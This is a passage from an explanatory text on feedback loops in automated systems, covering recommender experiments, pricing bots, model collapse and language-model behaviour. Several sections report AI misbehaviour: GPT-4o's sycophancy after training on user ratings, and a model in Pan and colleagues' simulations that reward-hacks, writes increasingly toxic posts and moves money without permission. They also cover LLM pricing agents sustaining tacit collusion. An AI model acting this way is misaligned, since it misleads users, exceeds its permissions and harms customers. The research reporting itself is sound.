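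A cluster-randomised trial avoids this problem by randomly choosing which wards, hospitals or doctors get access to the model, then comparing patients' outcomes between the groups with and without it. If the model in the first example worked as described, 40 of every 1,000 patients would deteriorate in the wards that used it and 100 in the others. The trial would show this benefit even though the model's measured accuracy had fallen.

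Such trials are expensive, partly because patients in the same ward tend to have similar outcomes and so provide less independent evidence. The number of patients needed grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of patients per ward and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 100 patients per ward and a correlation of only 0.02, a trial needs about three times as many patients as one that randomises individuals.

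Trials also take a year or more, and by then the developers may have replaced the model. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* warns that a change like the new definition of sepsis would make a trial's results unreliable. That risk seems manageable, because the change affects wards with and without the model alike, and researchers can apply one definition to both. Replacing the model is a bigger problem, since a trial of the old version may not show whether the new one helps. Hospitals could instead keep withholding the output for a few randomly chosen patients, which would measure each version's accuracy but might deprive those patients of useful warnings, as *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) points out.

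## Do recommenders and chatbots change the people they learn from?

A recommender chooses which songs, videos, posts or products to show each person, usually by predicting what that person will click on or watch. Its choices affect the clicks that its developers later use to retrain it, much as a hospital's risk score affects the outcomes in patients' records. But clicks are harder to interpret than outcomes such as death, since someone may click on an item because they like it or only because it was at the top of the page.

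An item can come to look more popular than others in a recommender's data for three reasons, which people often confuse. The system may keep showing the item because people clicked on it earlier. The system's developers may read those clicks as evidence of a taste that people don't have. Or seeing the item repeatedly may change what people like.

### Early luck on a page with two songs

Suppose a music page lists two songs, A and B, that visitors like equally, and puts the one with more clicks on top. A visitor has a 30% chance of clicking the top song and a 10% chance of clicking the lower one, because many people never look below the top song.

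By chance, A gets the first click and goes on top. From then on it gains about 30 clicks per 100 visitors, while B gains about 10. B may still catch up through luck, but A has an 87% chance of ending up on top for good. If the first click had gone to B, B would have had the same advantage. This exposure effect is a reinforcing loop that doesn't require any change in people's tastes.

After 1,000 visitors, A has about 300 clicks and B about 100. If developers treat clicks as a measure of liking, their model will wrongly estimate that A is three times as popular and may start recommending similar songs elsewhere on the platform. Developers who know how much the top place increases clicks can correct for it and see that the songs are equally popular, even while A stays on top. A model's estimate of taste can also be wrong without any exposure effect, for example when a child uses a parent's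 account.

A preference effect occurs if hearing A repeatedly makes people like it more. The model's estimate of their tastes then becomes accurate because their tastes have changed to match it.

Swapping the songs would help separate these explanations. If only position mattered, 30% of visitors would now click on B and 10% on A. If months of listening had changed people's taste, regular visitors would click on A more than 10% of the time even in the lower position, while new visitors would not. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, since moving a song or correcting the data doesn't restore people's earlier taste.

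Pagan and colleagues simulated each of these effects on their recommendation platform. The platform showed an item to users whose predicted interest was above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one version, recommending an item raised the chance of a click by 20% and not recommending it lowered the chance by 20%, while users' real interest stayed the same. After about 10,000 steps, the retrained model's predictions were about 0.2 too high for the more interested of two groups and 0.2 too low for the other.

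In another version, the platform recorded clicks only from users to whom it had recommended the item. Its predictions soon became accurate for the more interested group but took much longer to improve for the other. In a third version, users' real interest rose when they received recommendations and fell when they didn't, so users moved towards opposite extremes. That split follows directly from the assumption that people lose interest in whatever the platform doesn't show them.

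### Simulations of narrowing and runaway interest

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, kept people's tastes fixed, so their simulation has no preference effect. It contains 100 users, each of whom chooses one new item per round. To choose, a user multiplies the appeal of each item by a factor that depends on its place *n* in the recommended list:

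n^(−0.8)

The factor is 1 for the first item and 0.16 for the tenth, so a user picks the tenth item over the first only if it appeals to them at least 6.3 times as much.

To measure how similar users' behaviour became, Chaney and colleagues took the items that either of two users had chosen and calculated the share chosen by both. They compared this share with the overlap under ideal recommendations, which rank items by their true value to each user. Some overlap is desirable, because people with similar tastes should often choose the same things.

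When the simulated platform trained its recommender only once, users' behaviour became slightly more similar than ideal, then returned to the ideal level. When the platform retrained every round, the excess similarity kept growing, with no matching gain in how much users benefited from their choices. This happened with all four realistic types of recommender tested. Recommending the most popular items made the whole population most alike. Users who benefited less tended to behave more like their nearest neighbours, which suggests that people with unusual tastes lose most.

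The result depends on how closely users follow the ranking, although Chaney and colleagues say it also held for other ranking factors. The simulation may understate what a recommender can contribute, because its users knew on average 98% of an item's value before choosing it. A real recommender can help people find items whose value they couldn't have judged beforehand.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, made the opposite choice and let tastes change. Interest in an item is a number *μ* with no upper or lower limit, and the probability of a click is

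1 / (1 + e^(−μ))

When the system shows an item, the user's interest in it, *μ*, rises by a fixed step if the user clicks and falls by the same step if the user ignores it. The probability of a click is 50% at *μ* = 0, so interest is equally likely to rise or fall at first. The probability is 73% at *μ* = 1, so interest tends to rise further, and 27% at *μ* = −1, so interest tends to fall further. The user may therefore become devoted to one item and avoid another, even though both started at zero and are equally good.

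Jiang and colleagues prove that interest eventually rises or falls past any limit and stays past it if two conditions hold. The first is that its steps are bounded, and the second is that its average change stays above some positive amount when interest is high and below some negative amount when it is low. Under much milder conditions, they prove only that interest will pass any limit at some time, though it may come back. A number that moves up and down purely at random also meets the milder conditions, so this weaker result isn't evidence of reinforcement.

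Jiang and colleagues simulated a system that showed a user five items at a time. The user's interests ran away faster when the system knew them perfectly than when it had to learn them by trial and error. They ran away slowest when the system showed items at random, but even that didn't stop the process. Jiang and colleagues propose a steady supply of new items, so that the system never has to show any one of them indefinitely. Their model leaves out boredom, which would make interest fall after many repetitions and could turn the loop into a balancing one.

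### What happened when researchers changed real feeds

Allison Chaney and Brandon Stewart, two of the researchers behind the simulation with fixed tastes, later helped to test whether recommendations change people's preferences. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 participants in total. The researchers built a YouTube-like site and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage.

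In three of the experiments, participants watched a video and then chose up to four more from lists of recommendations. A balanced list had two videos on the same side as the video they had just watched and two on the opposite side. A slanted list had three on the same side and one on the opposite side. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

The slanted lists changed what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. But the lists hardly changed opinions, which Liu and colleagues measured on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The experiments could reliably detect shifts as small as 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the study. Most comparisons showed no significant shift, and the two exceptions, both in one experiment, were 0.03 for conservatives and 0.05 for moderates who had started with a conservative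 video. The average would shift by 0.04 if 16% of people moved one step on every five-point question.

The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory that recommendations become ever more extreme. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage. Sequences that became more extreme had no more effect on opinions than sequences that stayed at one level. Liu and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out effects of long exposure or effects on a small, susceptible group. The recommendations in these experiments also weren't based on a viewer's history, so the experiments didn't test a system that learns from each person.

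Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) tested YouTube's recommender by deliberately giving it a false picture of users' tastes, in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*. They recruited 2,142 frequent YouTube users for a month and analysed data from 1,188 of them. For one group, a browser extension played news videos in a hidden tab every ten minutes during the second and third weeks. YouTube recorded these videos in the person's viewing history.

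| Share that was news | Week 1 | Weeks 2–3 | Week 4, after the hidden videos stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended videos | 7.9% | 16.4% | 19.0% |
| Videos people watched | 4.5% | 18.7% | 8.7% |

People's viewing shifted toward the false picture, and part of the shift lasted after the hidden videos stopped. A banner that reminded another group of the benefits of news had no detectable effect. Yu and colleagues also estimated how recommendations and viewing affected each other from one day to the next. A 1% rise in the share of news among recommendations led to a 0.16% rise in its share of viewing, while a 1% rise in its share of viewing led to a 0.02% rise in its share of recommendations.

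Multiplying these figures gives 0.0032, so only about a third of a per cent of an increase in recommendations comes back through viewing. The loop is reinforcing, but far too weak to cause runaway growth. However, a one-day estimate can miss slower effects, and recommendations in the fourth week show that YouTube's software responds to a longer history. The additional news had no measurable effect on political participation, polarisation or the accuracy of people's beliefs. The hidden videos came from sources balanced between left and right, so there was little reason to expect them to polarise anyone.

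Hosseinmardi et al. (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used automated accounts to separate the effect of recommendations from users' own choices. They concluded that viewing has mostly reflected individual preferences since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, and that recommendations have, if anything, had a moderating effect.

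Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, allowed larger experiments during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for randomly chosen users. The experiment lasted three months and covered 23,391 people on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram. The chronological feed made people spend less time on both platforms and see more political content, but it didn't significantly change polarisation or political knowledge.

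Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced what 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third, also for three months. They found no significant effect on eight measures of attitudes and could rule out changes larger than 0.12 standard deviations. (A standard deviation is a typical distance between one person's answer and the average.)

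An experiment on X changed how people felt about the other party by altering the tone of their feeds instead of the political balance. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices, then moved them up or down the feed. Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and seeing more made them feel about 2 degrees colder.

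An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain thought that this helps explain the mixed results of earlier experiments, because changing the ideological mix of what people see often does little, while changing how much animosity they see has a measurable effect. The expert also warned that the campaign's heated final phase may have made the effect larger than usual.

### How can the simulations and the experiments both be right?

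The experiments' results differ less than their headlines suggest. If people's feelings about the other party have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, the effect on X is 0.1 standard deviations, which is too small for the Facebook experiment on like-minded sources to rule out.

The simulations with fixed tastes don't conflict with the experiments, because they predict that people's behaviour becomes more similar, not that their opinions change. In both YouTube experiments, recommendations did change what people watched, as those simulations assume. The conflict is only over whether recommendations change preferences. Jiang and colleagues assume that a click strengthens interest and prove what follows if this goes on indefinitely, whereas the experiments measure how much people change in minutes, weeks or months. A small effect may build up or fade. The effect on X can't keep growing by 2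 degrees every ten days, since it would pass the end of the scale in less than two years, but ten days of data don't show where it would level off.

As in the Los Angeles policing trial, a randomised experiment misses any effect that reaches both groups. On Facebook, people with a chronological feed still saw posts by friends and publishers who had spent years learning which posts the algorithm promoted, so comparing the groups can't show how the algorithm had already changed what people post.

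Switching an algorithm off may also fail to reverse its effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned almost 5,000 users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards more conservative positions on several current issues, but those who switched the other way showed no comparable shift.

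The likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then kept appearing in the chronological feed. Meta's experiment only switched the algorithm off, so it couldn't have detected such an effect. But the X experiment found no significant change in party identification or hostility between parties, so it doesn't support the idea of runaway polarisation.

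### Chatbots that learn from approval

A chatbot can learn from its users much as a recommender does. Developers score a model's answers with a reward signal and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The signal can be users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-up shows that a person liked an answer at the time, but it may not show that the answer was true or helped them.

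On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, or too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

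The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. A calculation with invented figures shows how a modest change of weight can have this effect. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.9, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If the ratings have weight *w*, the totals are

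1.0 + 0.5w for the candid answer and 0.9 + 0.8w for the flattering one

The candid answer scores higher as long as *w* is below one-third. Above that, training favours flattery, although the main signal hasn't changed.

OpenAI's checks before the release didn't stop the update. Automated tests looked good, and the few users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release was specifically for sycophancy. The user trial was unlikely to expose the problem because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward signal, which was what people liked at the time.

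This false picture of what served users came through a retraining loop, in which people's ratings of earlier answers shaped the next model. OpenAI's account doesn't establish that the update changed anyone's lasting opinions. A further loop would require people to pick up something from the chatbot and return it in later training data. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) describes this as a general possibility but doesn't measure it.

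### Do people pick up a model's bias?

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested several steps of such a loop in experiments with 1,401 participants. In one task, people briefly saw 12 faces and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The first group answered "more sad" about 53% of the time, although the correct share was 50%. A neural network trained on their answers classified the faces as more sad about 65% of the time.

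A model can enlarge a bias in this way because it is trained to give the most likely answer. If people call a group of ambiguous faces sad 53% of the time, and nothing in the images predicts which ones they will call sad, a model will match their answers most often by answering "sad" every time.

Glickman and Sharot then showed the network's answers to new participants, who could change their own. Participants changed their answer about a third of the time when it differed from the network's, compared with about a ninth of the time when it differed from another person's. The share of their own first judgements that were "more sad" also rose, from about 50% before they worked with the network to about 56% while they were working with it. In a different task, working with an accurate algorithm made people more accurate, so this kind of influence isn't always harmful.

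Another experiment used pictures from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator that mostly produced White men when asked for a financial manager. After seeing such pictures, participants chose a White man as the person most likely to be a financial manager about 38% of the time, up from 32%. The experiments followed a bias from people to a model and from a model to people, but the network wasn't retrained on the judgements it had influenced, so they don't show whether the bias would keep growing or level off after more rounds.

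Later work looked at how a chatbot's agreement could affect the way people who seek its advice treat each other. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, including one in which people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Participants who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers as better and were more willing to use the model again, so training on their ratings would reinforce the sycophancy that had influenced them.

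In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated classifier to search 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a false belief. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for distortion.

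The classifier assessed only what a conversation might do, and the researchers couldn't follow most users afterwards to see whether their beliefs had changed. People who already held a false belief may also have been more likely to seek agreement and approve of it. Either way, developers who used these ratings as their only reward signal would train the chatbot to produce more such conversations.

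## What happens when automated systems feed on one another's output?

The feedback loops in hospitals, policing and news feeds pass through people, who take time to act and may ignore a program's output. When programs feed their output directly to one another, the loop can run unnoticed for days or do damage within minutes. These loops are usually hidden, because each program's owner knows about only half of the loop.

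### Two booksellers on Amazon

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory wanted to buy a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a classic out-of-print book. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91 (Eisen, 2011, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*).

The sellers of the new copies, profnath and bordeebook, each used a program that calculated its price from the other's. Eisen worked out the rules by watching the prices, and The Register (2011) quoted them. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

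0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

so they rose by about 27% a day and doubled roughly every three days. If the dearer copy cost 1.270589 times $1,730,045.91 when the researcher looked, ten more rounds would have brought it to within $50 of its actual peak. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), that peak was $23,698,655.93, on 18 April, when profnath noticed and brought the price down. From an ordinary price of $50, the same rules would take 55 rounds, or about eight weeks, to get there.

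Each rule was reasonable on its own. A seller who undercuts a rival by 0.17% has the cheapest new copy and gives up almost nothing. According to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and would have had to buy a copy to fill an order. If so, bordeebook was using profnath's price as a sensor for the cost of getting a copy, and the extra 27% was its margin. This would work only if profnath's price reflected the market, but it reflected only bordeebook's own price from a few hours earlier.

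Neither seller could have found the problem by testing its own program against a fixed price. If profnath had always charged $40, bordeebook would have charged $50.82 and stayed there. Prices spiralled because the product of the two multipliers was greater than 1. With profnath's rule unchanged, any bordeebook multiplier above 1.0017 would have sent both prices up without limit, and any smaller one would have sent them towards zero. Neither rule included the prices of the 15 used copies, which could have stopped the climb.

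### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

A similar misinterpretation of a number contributed to the flash crash, in which US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and the SEC, which regulate US futures and shares.

At 2:32 p.m., when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures that track the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

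The rule relied on a busy market being liquid, meaning that it has enough willing buyers to absorb a large sale without a big fall in price. That is often true, but that afternoon fast trading programs were buying contracts and reselling them to one another within seconds. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Volume was high even though few buyers wanted to keep what they bought. The high volume made the selling program sell faster, which gave the other programs more contracts to trade with one another.

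A simplified calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose unrelated trading amounts to 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands another *m* times within the minute. If S(t) is the number the program sells in minute *t*, then

S(t+1) = 0.09 × (10,000 + (1 + m)·S(t))

This has the same form as the forecast of attendance at a bar, with 0.09(1 + m) in place of *e*. If nobody resells the contracts, the program's sales settle at 989 a minute. They settle at 1,957 if each contract changes hands five more times, and at 9,000 if it changes hands nine more times. If *m* is above about 10.1, sales keep growing. The 9% limit is less cautious than it sounds because the program's own sales help determine the total from which the limit is calculated.

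A person selling so much would probably have slowed down as the price fell, creating a balancing loop. The program's rule did not include price, so it had no such loop. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading stopped the fall, and prices began to recover.

### How a price war can keep prices high

Unlike the booksellers' programs, which followed fixed rules, a learned pricing program changes its behaviour in response to its profits. Two such programs may arrive at high prices without any agreement between their owners.

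Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used a simulated market that shows why this can happen. Each unit costs a seller 1 to supply. If the two sellers charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first one sells

q₁ = 100·e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

units per round. The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy from neither. Putting some prices into this formula gives the following profits:

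| First seller's price | Second seller's price | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| 1.60 | 1.92 | 41 | 17 |

The competitive price is about 1.47, because at that price neither seller can gain by changing its own price alone. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.92. At 1.92, each seller is tempted to undercut the other and earn 41 instead of 34. But if the rival responds by charging 1.47 from then on, the seller that undercut will earn only 22 in every later round. Let δ be the value of a unit of profit in the next round compared with one now. Keeping the price high is at least as profitable as undercutting if

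34/(1 − δ) ≥ 41 + 22δ/(1 − δ)

which means that δ must be at least 7/19, or about 0.37. Sellers who care enough about future profits can therefore sustain high prices through the expectation of a price war. Economists call this tacit collusion.

Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that pricing programs can learn by trial and error to charge more than the competitive price. The programs used Q-learning, a method that estimates how much profit each price will eventually bring. After long training, they also answered a competitor's price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several rounds. Fish and colleagues note that critics doubted firms would use such programs, because training is slow and costly and competitors can exploit the trained programs.

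Language models can set prices without long training on the task. Fish and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. In each round, each copy received both sellers' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous round. The researchers told each copy to maximize long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or revealing that the rival was a program.

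Prices rose above the competitive level under both versions of the instructions. The version that repeated the importance of profit led to total profits close to a monopolist's. Prices were lower under the other version, which included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more units. Fish and colleagues report that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2, which they tested in February 2026.

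The paper also includes a conversation from October 2024 in which ChatGPT, running GPT-4, declined to help a user collude with other sellers. A refusal like this is poor evidence of how a model will set prices, because nobody in the experiment asked for collusion.

### Which programs keep prices high together?

Real competitors rarely use identical programs. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the programs differ, using DeepSeek-R1, an openly available language model. They called a program patient if its instructions stressed long-term profit.

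| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient language models | 36% |
| Four patient language models | 11% |
| Five patient language models | 3% |

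The profits in the earlier example explain some of these results. A short-sighted seller has a low δ, so it gains by undercutting its rival regardless of what happens later. A seller that can't see its rival's prices can't reliably detect and punish a price cut. The difference in model size hardly mattered, because the larger model tended to set the price and the smaller one followed. Three sellers reached higher prices than two but took longer.

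How a firm connects a model to the market may matter as much as which model it chooses. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Competition should push prices in such a market down almost to cost. Language models that chose a price every round, using a full record that included the rival's prices, still kept prices high. Language models that received a summary of their own profits and updated the probabilities of charging different prices every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive level.

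When Bichler and colleagues mixed different set-ups, one model sometimes set a high price while the other learned to charge slightly less. Both prices could stay above cost, although they never settled. An authority that inspected only the model and its instructions would therefore miss part of the cause.

Older learning methods mostly reached competitive prices in this market, but two copies of UCB, a method that favours options whose payoff it is still uncertain about, kept prices near the ceiling. Markets whose sellers learned only from their own profits took a median of about 600,000 rounds to become competitive, which is more than a year at one price a minute. Customers might therefore overpay for a long time even if theory predicts that prices will eventually become competitive.

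Evidence from real markets is thinner. Keppo and colleagues say that firms have used language models for pricing too recently to provide public data at scale. They cite a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that pricing algorithms raised margins only where all local competitors had adopted them. A loop between programs would produce this pattern, since a single program facing a human competitor would have no other program to respond to. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that firms using AI for pricing increased their markups faster. This is weaker evidence of a loop, because a program can also raise a firm's markup simply by predicting demand well.

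### Models trained on generated data

Programs also affect one another through training data. People publish model-generated text and images, which developers later collect from the web. Kolt and colleagues add that some workers paid to label data use a model to do it. Generated material is hard to detect, so developers may not know how much of it they are using.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as the decline in a generative model's performance as developers train each new generation on more generated data. It lists three sources of the error that builds up over generations: a finite sample never represents its source perfectly, a model can't represent every pattern exactly, and training doesn't find the best model available.

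The sampling error alone is enough to cause collapse. Suppose a program fits a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, to 100 data points. It then draws 100 new points from the fitted curve, fits a new curve to those points alone, and repeats this. The usual estimate of the variance measures how far the points lie from their own average. Points lie closer to their own average than to the true one, so the estimate is too small. With *n* points, its expected value is (*n* − 1)/*n* times the true variance, as Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, note for the first fit. After *t* rounds with 100 points,

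expected variance = 0.99^t × original variance

After 100 rounds, the expected variance is about 37% of the original. The median is only about 13%, because a few runs in which the variance happened to stay large pull up the average. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when estimating the variance would correct the expected value, but the median would still fall to about 36%. The centre of the curve also moves, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

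Rare items can disappear much sooner. If a word makes up one in 1,000 words of a text, a random sample of 1,000 words has a 37% chance of missing it. A model that only counted words would then give it a probability of zero, and later models trained only on that model's output could not recover it.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term model collapse, and their 2024 paper made the problem widely known. In one experiment, they trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new version on text generated by the previous one. Performance declined from generation to generation, but much less when they kept a tenth of the original text in every round.

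### Does keeping the original data prevent collapse?

In a reply from the same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected to the assumption that each generation's data replaces all earlier data. Developers usually add new data to what they have. The researchers found that the damage stays within a fixed limit if developers keep the original data and add generated data to it.

Suppose the program in the bell-curve example keeps its 100 original points and adds 100 generated ones in every round. The new points are half of the total at first, then a third, then a quarter, so each round does less damage than the one before. The expected variance levels off at about 98.4% of the original instead of falling towards zero. Turgeman and Tirer prove more generally that when data accumulates, the expected loss of variance never exceeds twice the loss in the first fit (2% in this example), however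 much of the new data is generated.

The dispute has continued. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that accumulating data only delays collapse. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites work showing that accumulation prevents it only under certain mathematical conditions. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* says that even a small proportion of generated data can cause collapse.

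These claims conflict less than they seem to, because researchers define "collapse" differently. Some use it to mean damage that grows without limit, which excludes a variance that levels off at 98.4%. Turgeman and Tirer use a stricter definition, under which a model has collapsed if it never reaches the true distribution, however much data it receives. The same variance counts as collapse under that definition, and to prevent it developers must keep the original data and also keep adding real data.

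When a program estimates a normal distribution and can't tell real points from generated ones, the amount of real data it needs can be stated exactly. In each round, the real share of the new batch is multiplied by that batch's share of all data collected so far. The estimates approach the true values if and only if the sum of these products grows without limit.

With batches of equal size, the batch's share of all data is roughly 1/t in round *t*. If 1% of every batch is real, the sum is about

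0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …)

which grows without limit, though very slowly. Any fixed share of real data is therefore enough. The real share may even shrink towards zero if it does so slowly, for example in proportion to 1/log *t*. If it shrinks in proportion to 1/√*t*, the sum stays finite and some error remains forever.

A result about endless rounds is little guide to the next few generations, but Turgeman and Tirer also calculate how fast the estimated average improves. If less than half of each batch is generated, it improves as fast as it would with real data alone, apart from a constant factor. Above half, improvement slows sharply. In their model, halving the mean squared error normally takes about twice as much data, but if 90% of each batch is generated, it takes about 32 times as much. Detecting and removing generated data is therefore still worthwhile, even though the model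 would eventually become accurate without it.

The guarantee also depends on keeping old data. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) trained each generation of diffusion models, the type behind many image generators, on fresh real samples mixed with samples from the current model. With only 10% real data, errors built up and the distribution gradually spread out, so a developer who watched only for a loss of variety could miss this failure.

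Turgeman and Tirer observe that widely used models have kept improving while generated text has spread across the web. This is good evidence against rapid and unavoidable collapse, but the same models might have improved faster without that text. Developers also deliberately choose some generated data for training, and Kolt and colleagues note that such data was central to building reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. A developer who discards a model's wrong answers to mathematics problems before training adds information the model didn't have about which of its answers were right. However, *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* cites a finding that biased selection speeds up collapse.

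### When a model's own output returns in its context

A language model can also be part of a control loop without being retrained. The text it receives as input at each step, called its context, often includes its own earlier answers, the results of its actions and notes it has written.

Alexander Pan and colleagues studied such loops in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). In one simulation, a language model wrote Twitter posts to attract attention and received its earlier posts as input so that it could improve on them. Over repeated rounds, the posts became more engaging but also more toxic.

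In other simulated tasks, the model used software tools that sometimes returned errors, and its repeated attempts to work around them led to more harmful or forbidden actions. For example, a model that can't pay a bill because an account is nearly empty may move money from another account without permission. Pan and colleagues call this in-context reward hacking, because the model does better on the stated goal while causing harm that the goal doesn't cover. A single-question test can't reveal it, for the same reason that recorded drives can't reveal compounding error in a car.

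The pricing experiments provide direct evidence that a model's notes affect its later actions. Fish and colleagues returned to an earlier point in a run, replaced the model's notes with notes from another run that recommended avoiding a price war, and let the model continue. The model then set substantially higher prices than it had with its original notes. A note advising against a price war in one round can therefore help keep prices high in later rounds, although the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

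Mistakes can return in the same way. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested language models on a long series of simple steps, each of which was to look up a number and add it to a running total. A model made more mistakes when its context already contained its own earlier ones, an effect the paper calls self-conditioning. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which summarises the results, larger models in the same family were no less prone to it.

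When earlier mistakes make later ones more likely, the effect is greatest in long tasks. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, plus another percentage point for every earlier mistake in its context. Over 100 steps it will make 1.7 mistakes on average, compared with one if mistakes had no effect on later steps. Over 300 steps it will make about 19 instead of three. If its context contains only the latest 20 steps, the average over 300 steps is less than four, because old mistakes drop out before many new ones accumulate.

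*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that shortening the context in this way improved performance. This method works only if the model doesn't need the older text, which is true of a running total but not of most conversations. Telling the model to check its own work did not fully solve the problem, and the checking used up the available context faster.

Later models have partly overcome self-conditioning. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* reports that the effect disappears when models use a thinking mode, generating intermediate reasoning before each answer. It also finds that the difficulty of each step matters, since models that failed to keep a running total over many steps could still keep a counter that only went up by one. But it cites a 2025 study by Laban and colleagues in which models that took a wrong turn in a conversation did not recover.

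Thinking before each answer and shortening the context both act on the text inside the loop, so they can't undo what the model has already changed outside it. If a hostile post has drawn hostile replies, deleting the post from the model's context won't remove those replies from the next input.

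## How can engineers find these failures before deployment?

Engineers can look for false assumptions and feedback loops while a product is still being designed and changes are easy to make. A smartwatch that detects falls is a good example because it is simple but depends on sensors, people and retraining.

### Reviewing the assumptions

A team starts by listing the assumptions about the world that must hold for the watch to work as intended. For each one, the team asks what would make it false and whether the watch itself could cause that. Most of the assumptions below come from *Gathering Requirements*.

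| Assumption | What would make it false | How the watch could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The wearer keeps the watch on and charged | Forgetfulness, a bath | False alarms lead people to leave it in a drawer |
| The watch moves only when its wearer moves | Someone shakes it on a nightstand | Its own vibrating alert disturbs the sensor |
| The phone is within Bluetooth range | The phone is in another room | People who trust the watch stop carrying the phone |
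| GPS shows where the wearer fell | Walls block the signal | No obvious way |
| Pressing "I'm fine" means the wearer is fine | Embarrassment | Repeated false alarms teach people to press without thinking |
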